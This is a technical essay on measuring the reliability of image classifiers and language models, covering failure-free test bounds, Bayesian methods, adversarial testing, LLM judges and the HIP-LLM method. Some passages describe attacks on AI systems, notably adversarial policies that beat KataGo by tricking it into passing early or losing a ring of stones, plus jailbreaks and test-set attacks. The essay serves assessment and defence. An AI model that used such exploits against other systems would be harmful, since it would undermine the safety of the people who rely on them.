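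Running tests faster than real time helps only if the system handles few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time for the flight target is 1.3 years if a system receives one input a day and 1.1 million years if it receives ten a second. Many processors could run a classifier on recorded images in parallel, but someone would still have to label the images. A network that handles one independent input a minute and must meet the level 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would need to process about 18 billion labelled inputs without a failure.

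The remaining way is to run several versions of a program and let them vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can establish independence at this level without the testing it was supposed to replace. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Networks trained on similar data have the same problem.

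Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 with Bayesian statistics, which treats the failure rate as uncertain and updates a belief about it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure survives another t hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For an observer with no prior knowledge of a system, 1,000 failure-free hours imply a 50% chance that it will survive another 1,000 hours and a 0.1% chance that it will survive a million. The observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours to give it even odds of surviving another billion. Prior knowledge changes the result only if it is very strong. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and claims even odds of surviving a million must essentially have believed that before testing.

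The limit is on what people can know about a system's reliability before it goes into use, and it does not rule out very reliable software. In 2000 Littlewood and Strigini cited an estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for some control and monitoring systems, and a tentative estimate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ for certain avionics software. Both estimates draw on experience in use, so nobody could have made them before deployment.

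Designers can avoid part of the problem by demanding less of the complex component. Littlewood considers a complex main system with a backup simple enough that engineers might prove it free of faults. If the main system fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that the backup has a fault, then

P(both fail) ≤ 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

This assumes that whether the backup has a fault is independent of whether the main system fails, which is more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently. The inequality holds even in the worst case, in which a faulty backup fails every time the main system does.

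Zhao and colleagues mention a similar arrangement for neural networks in their 2020 safety framework. A smaller classifier, simple enough for formal verification, takes over whenever the main one has low confidence. This arrangement would not catch errors that the main classifier makes with high confidence.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may have some justified prior knowledge, but not enough to assume the conclusion. Ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible value of θ, which few assessors could defend. Zhao and colleagues warn that convenient choices, such as treating all values of θ as equally likely, add unjustified assumptions that can make the result dangerously optimistic when there are few or no failures.

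Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, for instance that θ is at most 10⁻⁴ with 90% confidence, that the average of θ is below some value, or that the software has a certain chance of being perfect. The method then uses the prior distribution that gives the worst prediction among all those that fit this belief.

For a belief of the first kind, the worst case is easy to find. Let φ be the prior confidence that θ is at most ε, and let p be the target, which is larger than ε. Among the good values, the one that a failure-free test supports least is ε itself, so the worst prior puts all of φ there. Among the values that miss the target, the ones most likely to pass lie just above p, so the worst prior puts the remaining 1 − φ there. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that θ meets the target is at least

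φ(1 − ε)^n / [ φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n ]

The table gives the number of tests needed when ε is 10⁻⁴ and the target is 10⁻³.

| Prior confidence φ that θ ≤ 10⁻⁴ | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | 2,663 |
| 50% | 3,270 | 5,103 |
| 10% | 5,710 | 7,543 |
| Failure-free bound, no prior | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A well-founded belief of 90% reduces the number of tests needed for 95% confidence by more than two-thirds. With a belief of 50%, the method requires slightly more tests than the simple bound, because it assumes that the other half of the probability lies just beyond the target.

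Prior confidence that a program has no faults helps much more. If an assessor is 90% confident of this before testing, and the program then passes a long series of demands, the worst-case probability that it also passes a second series of the same length is about 97%. The observer without prior knowledge could claim only 50%.

This approach is mostly unavailable for neural networks, because disagreement among labellers keeps even the best classifier's error rate above zero. Belief in a small positive ε provides less assurance over long periods. With θ = 10⁻⁴, the chance of handling 10,000 inputs without a failure is only 37%, even if the belief is correct.

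Zhao and colleagues propose to derive the prior belief φ from evidence collected during development, such as formal verification of a network's robustness. An unsuccessful adversarial search could also raise φ, and this may be the most direct use of such a search in a reliability claim. But the assessor would have to justify the size of the increase, because φ strongly affects the number of tests needed. In the table, lowering φ from 90% to 50% increases that number fourfold.

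The published theorems on conservative inference also keep the main assumptions of the failure-free bound, which are that inputs are independent and that neither the network nor the operational profile changes. Zhao and colleagues say that justifying or relaxing these assumptions is an open challenge, and that changes in the profile are a major problem for every argument based on field testing.

### Road mileage as evidence

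Self-driving cars are the best-known attempt to collect evidence of this kind. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, at the RAND Corporation, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The failure-free bound at 95% confidence is therefore

3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the assessor would have to observe nearly 100 deaths.

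Driverless fleets have since driven far more miles than 100 test cars could. Waymo published a comparison of its cars with a benchmark for human drivers, covering the 56.7 million miles the cars had driven without a human driver by January 2025, and found significantly fewer injury crashes. At the death rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Even zero deaths would only have shown, at 95% confidence, that the rate for Waymo's cars was below about 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate. Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same mileage can support a conclusion about them.

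The conditions on the failure-free bound apply here too. Software in such fleets changes, and under Littlewood's cautious rule only the miles since the last change would count towards a claim about the current version. The miles also come from particular cities and roads, so they are weak evidence about others. But mileage has an advantage over any test of the network alone, because it reflects the effect of everything in the vehicle that might prevent a misreading from becoming a crash.

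### Rules for learned components

In 2022 Dong and colleagues wrote that systems with learned components lacked validated standards. Testing based on the operational profile was established practice for conventional software and was supported by industry standards, but it was still at an early stage for learned components.

Standards bodies and regulators have tried to fill the gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses artificial intelligence in safety functions, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440, the specification developed to follow it, is meant to add them. ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance for road vehicles, takes the component's target error rate as given. In guidance issued in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for bounds on how well a network's performance carries over to new inputs, and treats robustness as a separate objective.

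Adversarial testing fits the robustness part of such guidance. It does not supply a failure rate in the sense of IEC 61508, because its inputs do not follow the same distribution as the inputs met in use. An adversarial search that finds no failures in 46,050 attempts therefore does not support a θ below 10⁻⁴, although the number of tests is the same as in the table. An assessor could still use the result as supporting evidence, as the Sizewell experts did with their unrepresentative tests, but the resulting number would rest on expert judgement.

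The table compares the starting point of an assessor of conventional software with that of an assessor of a neural network.

| | Conventional software | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Developers can usually write down the allowed outputs and trace the code back to them | The training data describe the task incompletely, and nobody can trace the parameters to requirements |
| Coverage | Code that no test has run is a visible gap | Almost every input runs the same code, and neuron coverage is an unreliable guide to failures |
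| Repair | Programmers can change a few lines, but cautious assessors restart the count | Retraining changes parameters that affect every input, so the case for restarting is stronger |
| Operational profile | Engineers in the nuclear and aircraft industries have long simulated operation accurately | Camera images vary in ways that are hard to list or simulate |
| Oracle | A specification can often settle whether an output is correct | People usually have to label new inputs, and their errors can exceed the target for θ |

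An image classifier with fixed parameters is easier to assess in one respect, because it usually keeps no memory of earlier images, so each image is a separate input. It therefore avoids the problem that ruled out the operating system's 10⁸ hours, as long as the assessor accounts for the similarity between neighbouring frames. A network that tracks objects over time carries information from one frame to the next, so the assessor has to treat a whole sequence as one test.

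## When rare failures still matter

The case for concentrating on failures that are common in use depends on four premises:

- All failures do about the same amount of harm.
- Nobody chooses inputs in order to make the network fail.
- The assessor knows the operational profile, and it does not change.
- The network still has failures that are common in use.

Each premise is false for some critical applications, and the right response depends on which one it is.

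### Failures that do more harm than others

The failure probability θ gives a misread stop sign the same weight as a misread parking sign. To include harm, let c(x) be the cost of a failure on input x, in money, injuries or any other unit. The expected harm per input is

R = Σ Q(x) c(x), over all x on which the network fails.

A failure that has a probability of 10⁻⁷ and does 10,000 units of harm adds 10⁻³ to the expected harm, R. One that has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and does 1 unit of harm adds 10⁻⁴. The rarer failure therefore adds ten times as much to R, even though the other is a thousand times as likely.

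Frankl and colleagues leave harm out of their model but suggest applying their results separately to each level of severity. An assessor could then set a strict limit for misreadings that can cause a collision and a looser one for those that only slow the vehicle down. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the example of spam filters in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Hiding an important email does more damage than letting an advertisement through, and designers of spam filters already allow for this.

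Unequal harm is a reason to weight failures by harm as well as frequency. In the earlier example with one large failure region and 1,000 small ones, the small regions together cause 1% of failures. After 1,000 tests, debug testing would reduce expected harm more than operational testing only if a failure in a small region were about 160 times as harmful as one in the large region. That is unlikely for faint pixel patterns, because the harm from misreading a sign depends on what the sign says and where the vehicle is, not on which pixels changed.

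In a targeted search, the tester looks for one particular error, such as reading "stop" as "speed limit 50", and can choose errors that a hazard analysis has identified as dangerous. A random sample of use would need about ten million labelled inputs to include one failure with a probability of 10⁻⁷, so a search may be the only practical way to find such a failure before it causes an accident. To estimate R, the tester can include a larger share of dangerous situations in the labelled sample than occurs in use, then weight each failure by its severity and the inverse of its selection probability.

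### A rare failure in a large fleet

A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If a million cars each drive for an hour a day, their networks process about 1.1 × 10¹¹ frames daily. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per frame occurs about 1,080 times a day, or once every 80 seconds, although each driver goes about two and a half years between failures.

Frames of the same sign tend to fail together, so if each misread sign stays in view for two seconds, the 1,080 failing frames come from only 18 signs. There are then fewer incidents, but each is more dangerous because the car has no correct reading in the neighbouring frames. If the failing frames were isolated instead, software that compares several frames before acting would probably discard most of the misreadings.

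Safeguards elsewhere in the vehicle also reduce the harm. Gilmer and colleagues point out that designers of self-driving cars must handle errors in sign detection anyway, since stop signs blow over, go missing or appear on pedestrians' shirts. If a map of known stop signs and an obstacle detector prevent harm in 99% of the 18 cases, one harmful misreading still occurs every five or six days. This estimate assumes that the safeguards work as well in these cases as in others, but fog that hides a sign from the camera may also hide an obstacle.

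A larger fleet increases every kind of failure by the same factor, so it does not change which kinds matter most. In this fleet, a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁴ occurs 10.8 million times a day. A large fleet justifies requiring a lower θ and spending more on testing, but the tester should still deal with frequent failures first.

The fleet will also encounter the failure that occurs in 10⁻⁸ of frames within minutes, whereas a tester would have to label about 300 million random frames for a 95% chance of including it. But the fleet's failure happens on the road, and someone still has to notice it.

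### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Suppose a share a of all inputs comes from attackers, who succeed with probability s. The overall failure probability is

(1 − a) θ + a s

If the failure rate in ordinary use, θ, is 10⁻⁶, one input in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and the attack success rate, s, is 90%, the total failure probability is about 0.0009. Nearly all of it comes from the attacks, so reducing θ further would barely lower the total. To reduce s, the tester has to find the failures that an attacker could find, however rare they are in ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues exclude attackers from their argument for frequency-based testing, so it does not conflict with worst-case search for security.

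Attacks on a program that plays the board game Go show how far apart θ and s can be. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit a fixed copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

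They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new attacker, which, like the first, loses to human amateurs. The new attacker led KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. It won all 1,048 games against the version without look-ahead and 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players.

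The positions that defeat KataGo are presumably rare in ordinary games. KataGo learned by playing against itself, which Wang and colleagues expect to remove weaknesses that are easy to discover. But human experts can learn the second attacker's method and use it to beat several superhuman programs consistently. Once players know about a weakness, the positions that expose it can quickly become common. KataGo's weakness also persisted in versions that had trained against the attack.

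A worst-case search is useful for security only if it covers what attackers can do. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make changes that people cannot detect, and found no compelling example. Spammers write their messages from scratch, people who illegally stream a boxing match can crop or re-film the picture, and someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, so none of these attackers has to stay inside a small norm ball.

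The same paper tests the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Drawing a line at a random angle across the image caused an error after a median of six attempts. Another attack, which changed only background pixels, succeeded on every image. Robustness to PGD inside a norm ball is therefore weak evidence of robustness against attackers who can make larger changes.

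Some attackers need only submit ordinary, unmodified inputs until the system fails on one, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. If the system fails on each input independently with probability θ, the attack succeeds within n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^n, which is 87% for θ = 0.02 and 100 attempts. Against this attacker, a lower θ improves security, and a defence that reduces ordinary accuracy makes the system easier to attack.

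In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended network did better overall than an undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time. A spam filter could easily face attacks that often, but a fleet of vehicles on a motorway probably would not.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, adds that an attacker cares how easy an error is to find and repeat. The fast gradient sign method finds an error for most undefended networks with very high probability, even though the inputs it can produce have zero volume in the input space. An assessor could therefore measure a failure rate of practically zero in every norm ball even though this attack almost always succeeds.

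### Adversarial examples and errors under random noise

Adversarial examples can also provide evidence about errors that no attacker causes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by an independent random amount. For a linear classifier, which separates classes by a flat boundary, the distance d from an image to the nearest failure is

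d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the failure rate under that noise, and Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. For a failure rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33. If a linear classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, its nearest error is therefore 0.23 from the original. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far away.

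Neural networks have curved boundaries, but those that Ford and colleagues tested on CIFAR10 and ImageNet mostly stayed close to the formula. In one example, the formula predicted a failure at a distance of 0.081, and PGD found one at 0.159. Ford and colleagues also apply a theorem: if any classifier's failure rate μ under noise of standard deviation σ is below 50%, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of a failure.

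One can also use the formula to estimate the failure rate from the distance to the nearest failure. If that distance doubled to about 0.46, the failure rate under the same noise would fall from 1% to less than two in a million. This is a strong reason to treat adversarial results as relevant to reliability, since a search that finds no nearby failures suggests that the network will make few errors under noise.

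The relationship is much less dependable for other disturbances. Adversarial training improved accuracy under noise and blur, but under the most severe loss of contrast the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. It also did much worse in fog, so choosing the network with the more distant failures could increase θ for a fleet that often drives in fog.

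*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compared ordinary and adversarial errors on a controlled visual task. With practically unlimited training data, ordinary errors lay close to the true boundary between classes, where people also found the images harder. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Limiting the search to the kind of images the task produces reduced the number of adversarial errors by 90%, and the remaining ones resembled ordinary errors. On this task, then, most failures found by an unrestricted search did not resemble the errors the network would make in use.

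Restricting the search in this way does not always remove most of the failures. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) describes an artificial task in which a network must tell apart points on two concentric, high-dimensional spheres. The network misclassified fewer than one point in 10 million, but most points were very close to a failure even when the search stayed on the spheres. A very low θ may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who can make small changes.

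### When the profile is uncertain or changes

Even without attackers, assessors seldom know the operational profile exactly. Guerriero and colleagues warn that a sample chosen to imitate expected use may overestimate accuracy if actual use differs. The difference can be hard to see. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier on images with heavy noise. It classified 57% correctly when they added the noise in the computer's memory, but only 10% when they used the published versions of the noisy images, which also contained compression artefacts. An operator who changed how cameras compress their images could cause a similar drop without noticing any difference in the pictures.

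The lower a network's claimed failure probability, the more the claim depends on an accurate profile. If other inputs replace a share δ of those in the original profile, the failure probability θ can rise by at most δ. Replacing 1% of the inputs could at worst raise θ from 0.02 to about 0.03, but it could also raise θ from 10⁻⁴ to about 0.01, which would make failures about 100 times as common.

Zhao, writing about language models, suggests using sets or intervals of plausible profiles when nobody can justify exact frequencies. The assessor can then calculate the lowest and highest θ that these intervals allow. The table shows this calculation for an invented sign classifier.

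| Type of input | Failure rate | Plausible share of inputs | Share giving lowest θ | Share giving highest θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign by day | 0.001 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Clean sign by night | 0.002 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Wet or dirty sign | 0.020 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Sign half hidden by branches | 0.500 | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

To find the highest θ, the assessor first gives every type its lowest plausible share. These shares add up to 0.76. The assessor then distributes the remaining 0.24, starting with the type that has the highest failure rate and moving to the next highest when a type reaches its upper limit. This gives θ = 0.054. Starting with the lowest failure rate instead gives the lowest θ, 0.007. Half-hidden signs account for 96% of the gap, so counting how often they occur would narrow the range far more than further tests on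 clean signs would.

This gives testers a reason to examine rare types of input before they become common. A tester who knows that the network misreads half of all partly hidden signs can recalculate θ as soon as the fleet moves from motorways to country lanes. Testers still have to estimate the failure rate for each type from a representative sample.

The bound covers only the types on the list. If the assessor assumes that 1% of inputs are of some unknown type and that the network fails on all of them, the highest θ rises from 5.4% to 6.3%.

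Allowing for more and more profiles eventually leads to worst-case testing. If every distribution of inputs is possible and the network fails on even one input, some distribution contains only failing inputs, so the highest θ is 1. The assessor can then only ask whether a failure exists, which a search such as PGD can help answer. Most operators know enough about how the network will be used to rule out such extreme profiles.

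### When only rare failures remain

Even when use is stable and well understood, the best choice of tests changes as testing continues. As mentioned earlier, the best way to divide a fixed total detection rate among failure regions approaches equal shares in a long campaign. For two regions that both deserve some of it, Frankl and colleagues show that the best division for T tests satisfies

q₁(1 − d₁)^(T−1) = q₂(1 − d₂)^(T−1)

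Suppose the first region is 100 times as likely to cause a failure in use as the second, and the two detection rates must add up to 1%. With 100 tests, the tester should assign the whole 1% to the first region. The second region should get 27% of that total with 1,000 tests and 48% with 10,000. In a longer campaign, the tester is more likely to find the common failure anyway, so extra effort on it brings less benefit. The same paper describes programs for which debug testing is better in a short campaign, operational testing in a longer one and debug testing again in a very long one, and suggests combining the methods in different phases.

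In a very reliable system, operational tests almost never find failures. Suppose the only remaining failure region has a failure rate of 10⁻⁸. A million operational tests have a 1% chance of finding it, while 50,000 tests from a search with a detection rate of 10⁻⁴ have a 99% chance. This helps explain why, according to Frankl and colleagues, experienced developers of software such as flight controls are deeply disturbed by the suggestion that they give up debug testing.

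Frankl and colleagues also warn that debug testing may not improve such a system, because a search can be poorly suited to finding the remaining failures or can find only failures too rare to matter.

Debug testing also cannot demonstrate an improvement it achieves. If the repair removes the last region, θ falls from 10⁻⁸ to zero. Before or after the repair, a million operational tests without a failure would support only the claim that θ is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. Detecting a difference this small would take an infeasible number of operational tests.

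Retraining could also cancel the benefit by creating one new error in every 100 million inputs, which no practical test would reveal. Adding a hand-written rule is less risky when the failure is simple enough to describe. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early hardly affected its strength. The version with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against the version without it.

A small labelling budget can cause a similar difficulty even when a network is much less reliable. At a failure rate of 1%, a random sample of 200 inputs contains two failures on average, which gives very little data for retraining. A team in this position can search for more failures and keep a separate random sample for estimating θ.

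## The same problem in large language models

A large language model writes text in reply to a prompt. One user may ask it to translate a letter and the next may ask it to write a program, so its inputs vary far more than photographs of road signs do. Testers search for its failures with adversarial prompts, designed to make the model give wrong answers or break its rules. A jailbreak, for example, gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. If 300 of 1,000 jailbreak attempts succeed, the 30% success rate does not estimate θ, just as the success rate of a search for misread images does not.

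Zhao extends this criticism to benchmarks of hard tasks. Their developers select tasks that expose weaknesses and do not try to reproduce any particular user's mix of tasks, so he places these benchmarks closer to debug testing than to operational testing. A model can fail many of the tasks and still be reliable for someone who rarely needs them, just as a program can contain many 5,000-year faults and still rarely fail.

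Zhao accepts that benchmarks are useful for comparing models and detecting regressions. He also concedes that a benchmark can support a reliability claim if its sampling matches the intended use or a justified argument connects the two. Suppose 5% of a law firm's questions resemble those in a hard legal benchmark, on which a model fails 40% of the time, and the model fails on 1% of the firm's other questions. Then

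θ = 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0295

The firm can take the 40% from the benchmark only if the benchmark's questions are typical of the hard questions the firm receives. The other figures have to come from the firm's own records and tests. As with weighted sampling, weighting the results cannot correct for kinds of question that nobody tested.

### What counts as one use and one failure

An image classifier's reliability is usually measured per image, but a language model's can be measured per prompt, per conversation or per task. If a support service answers 1% of prompts wrongly and the errors are independent, then 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, of 20-prompt conversations contain at least one error. Anyone reporting an error rate therefore has to say which unit it refers to.

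Zhao describes a hypothetical service that answers billing questions. One unit is a conversation about one disputed bill. The conversation ends when the service gives an answer or transfers the customer to a person, when the customer gives up, or when it reaches a length limit. Serious failures include giving materially wrong advice, disclosing private account information and falsely reporting that the problem is solved. The company will accept the service only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%.

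In the example, the estimated failure probability is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%. The evidence therefore does not support acceptance, although the true probability may still be below the limit. Twelve failures in 670 independent conversations would give about these figures. If the failure rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need about 1,500 conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%.

Many outcomes fall between success and failure. Zhao cites a study by Zhou and colleagues that classified answers as correct, avoidant or incorrect. Models trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but they avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible. The effect of such training on reliability can therefore depend on whether the user counts an avoided question as a failure.

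### Judges that make mistakes

People in Zhou and colleagues' study overlooked some wrong answers, particularly to difficult questions. Testers often use another language model as the judge because it can check far more answers than people can. Zhao lists known biases of such judges, which can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position or answers written by the same model. Comparing two judges will not reveal a bias they share, so he recommends that experts check a sample of the judgements.

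The assessor can use this sample to correct the estimate. If the judge detects a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good answers, then

θ = (share of answers flagged − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the judge flags 3% of answers, detects 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is 0.02 / 0.79, or 2.5%. If the judge wrongly flags 2% instead, the estimate falls to 1.3%.

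False alarms become a larger problem as failures become rarer. If one answer in 100,000 is a failure, a million answers contain about ten failures. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 would also produce about 1,000 false alarms, so people would have to check about 100 flagged answers for each real failure they found.

### Random outputs, wording, memory and updates

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a correct answer once and a wrong one the next time. The pass or fail mark for each input then becomes a probability p(x) that an answer to prompt x is a failure, and

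θ = Σ Q(x) p(x), over all prompts x

One answer to each randomly drawn prompt is enough for an unbiased estimate of θ. For a fixed number of answers, testing new prompts gives a more precise estimate than repeating old ones, because repeats give no information about how failure rates differ between prompts.

Small changes in wording also affect accuracy. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. How often the format causes failures in use depends on which formats people choose, so this range alone is not enough to estimate it. Zhao proposes estimating how often each task occurs and, separately, how often users phrase it in each way. This resembles the cell method for images, with tasks as the cells and their different wordings as the points inside them.

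Within a conversation, an early mistake can lead to others. Suppose a tester collects 2,000 replies from 200 conversations of ten replies each, and the correlation between failures in the same conversation is 0.5. The usual formula for grouped data gives an effective sample size of

2,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 364

A confidence interval calculated as if the 2,000 replies were independent would be less than half as wide as it should be. Starting a new conversation for each test removes this dependence but misses failures that build up over a long conversation.

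Evidence can also become outdated without the user noticing. Zhao cites a comparison by Chen and colleagues in which versions of ChatGPT only months apart behaved substantially differently. The company can also change the model's hidden instructions, the documents it retrieves or the filters on its answers. Zhao recommends recording the versions of the service and the judge separately, since a new judge can change the measured failure rate even if the service stays the same.

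### HIP-LLM

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical method called HIP-LLM. It defines a model's reliability as the probability that the model completes the next n tasks without a failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from the operational profile. If the probability of failure per task, θ, is known, this reliability is (1 − θ)^n, as for conventional software. A task may include several related prompts, but the model must start each task with no memory of earlier ones.

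HIP-LLM groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as Python and C++. Results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others in the same domain, because the method assumes that related subdomains require similar skills. It treats the domains as independent. The assessor weights the subdomain estimates by their shares of use to get an estimate for each domain, then combines the domain estimates in the same way.

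A simplified calculation shows how information passes between subdomains. Let μ be the success rate that the assessor expects in a domain, and ν the number of imaginary earlier tasks that this expectation is worth. After C successes in N real tasks, the estimated success rate for a subdomain is

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

In the full method, μ and ν are themselves uncertain, and the results from all subdomains update them. HIP-LLM uses a set of prior distributions instead of asking the assessor for one exact prior, and it reports the range of results.

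Suppose the assessor expects a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9 and gives this expectation the weight of 30 to 100 imaginary tasks. If the model solves 5 of 10 C++ tasks, the estimate lies between 0.73 and 0.86, so it depends heavily on the prior. If it solves 900 of 1,000 Python tasks, the range is only 0.89 to 0.90.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two coding and two reading benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions from secondary-school exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% on BoolQ and 84.0% on RACE-H. The table combines these scores, taken as exact, for two invented mixes of tasks.

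| Mix of BoolQ and RACE-H | GPT-4o, one task | GPT-4o, ten in a row | Sonnet 4.5, one task | Sonnet 4.5, ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 83.8% | 17% | 88.8% | 30% |
| 20% and 80% | 62.3% | 0.9% | 85.2% | 20% |

Changing the mix lowers GPT-4o's chance of ten correct answers in a row by a factor of about 19, but lowers Sonnet 4.5's by only a third. GPT-4o has the better success rate only if BoolQ questions make up more than about 97% of use.

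GPT-4o is an old model, and its RACE-H score of 55.2% may be wrong. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same test, and elsewhere the paper ranks GPT-4o second of the four models on RACE-H. The effect of the profile does not depend on this score. The paper's default profile weights benchmarks by size, so reading makes up 85.1% of use and coding 14.9%. Under this profile, Sonnet 4.5 succeeds on about 81% of tasks, but swapping the two shares would lower this to about 54%.

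Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say they used these benchmark weights in place of real usage data, which they did not have. They also checked the method on simulated data with a true success rate of 58.6%. With 1,900 simulated tasks and the correct profile, the median estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, depending on the prior. This range falls just below the true rate because it reflects only the choice of prior. The 90% interval, which also includes sampling error, ran from 54.5% to 61.0%.

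### Several models and a vote

Developers increasingly combine several language models, sometimes by having them vote on an answer. *More Agents, More Reliable?* extends HIP-LLM to such systems. Its case study is a program that reads European Chemicals Agency web pages and extracts the official hazard statements for a substance. An answer counts as correct only if its statements exactly match those on the official record.

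The study gave pages for nine substances to three models, ten times each, and excluded 3 of the 270 calls because of server errors. A voting program kept each hazard statement that a majority of the models reported. The study assumed a profile of 20% substances with one hazard statement and 80% with several. The last column of the table gives the range of estimated failure probabilities under different priors.

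| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, from observed results | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

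The calculation assumes that the vote fails whenever at least two models fail or the voting program itself does. If Φ is the probability that at least two models fail and v the probability that the voting program fails, then

θ = v + (1 − v)Φ

For substances with several statements, the highest estimates for the three models are 2.6%, 12.9% and 43.7%. If the models fail independently, Φ is 6.8%, mostly because the two weaker models can outvote the best one. With v = 0.1%, θ is 6.9%. Voting therefore protects users from the worst model, but the study does not show that it is more reliable than the best model alone. If the voting program failed on 5% of inputs, the system would be little better than Gemini alone, with a failure probability of 8.3% to 10.8%.

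The combining rule also needs testing, because the vote's only wrong result came from a case that the formula does not cover. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree, and one of them omitted a statement.

The study also replaced the fixed 20% share of single-statement substances with a range from 5% to 35%. This widened the estimate for the vote from 3.6–6.2% to about 2.9–6.7%. Uncertainty about the models therefore contributed more to the width than uncertainty about the profile did.

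Nine substances are too few for firm conclusions about these systems. When the study counted each substance once instead of ten times, the range was 0.4% to 34% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 41% for the vote. The profile would also be hard to measure in operation, because the number of hazard statements is what the system is supposed to find. The study suggests sorting inputs by a feature known beforehand, such as molecular size.

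### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A company may test a model on 1,000 prompts before release, and the model may then receive millions a day. By the failure-free bound, 1,000 tests without a failure show only that θ is below about 0.3%, which allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from how close the tested prompts came to causing them.

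For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that a random answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour. Two prompts may both get a refusal when tested once, even if one has an elicitation probability of one in a billion and the other one in a thousand. Let p_n be the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−log p_n = C · n^(−b)

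where C and b are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and extend the curve to larger n. The theory of extreme values gives some reason to expect this shape for many distributions.

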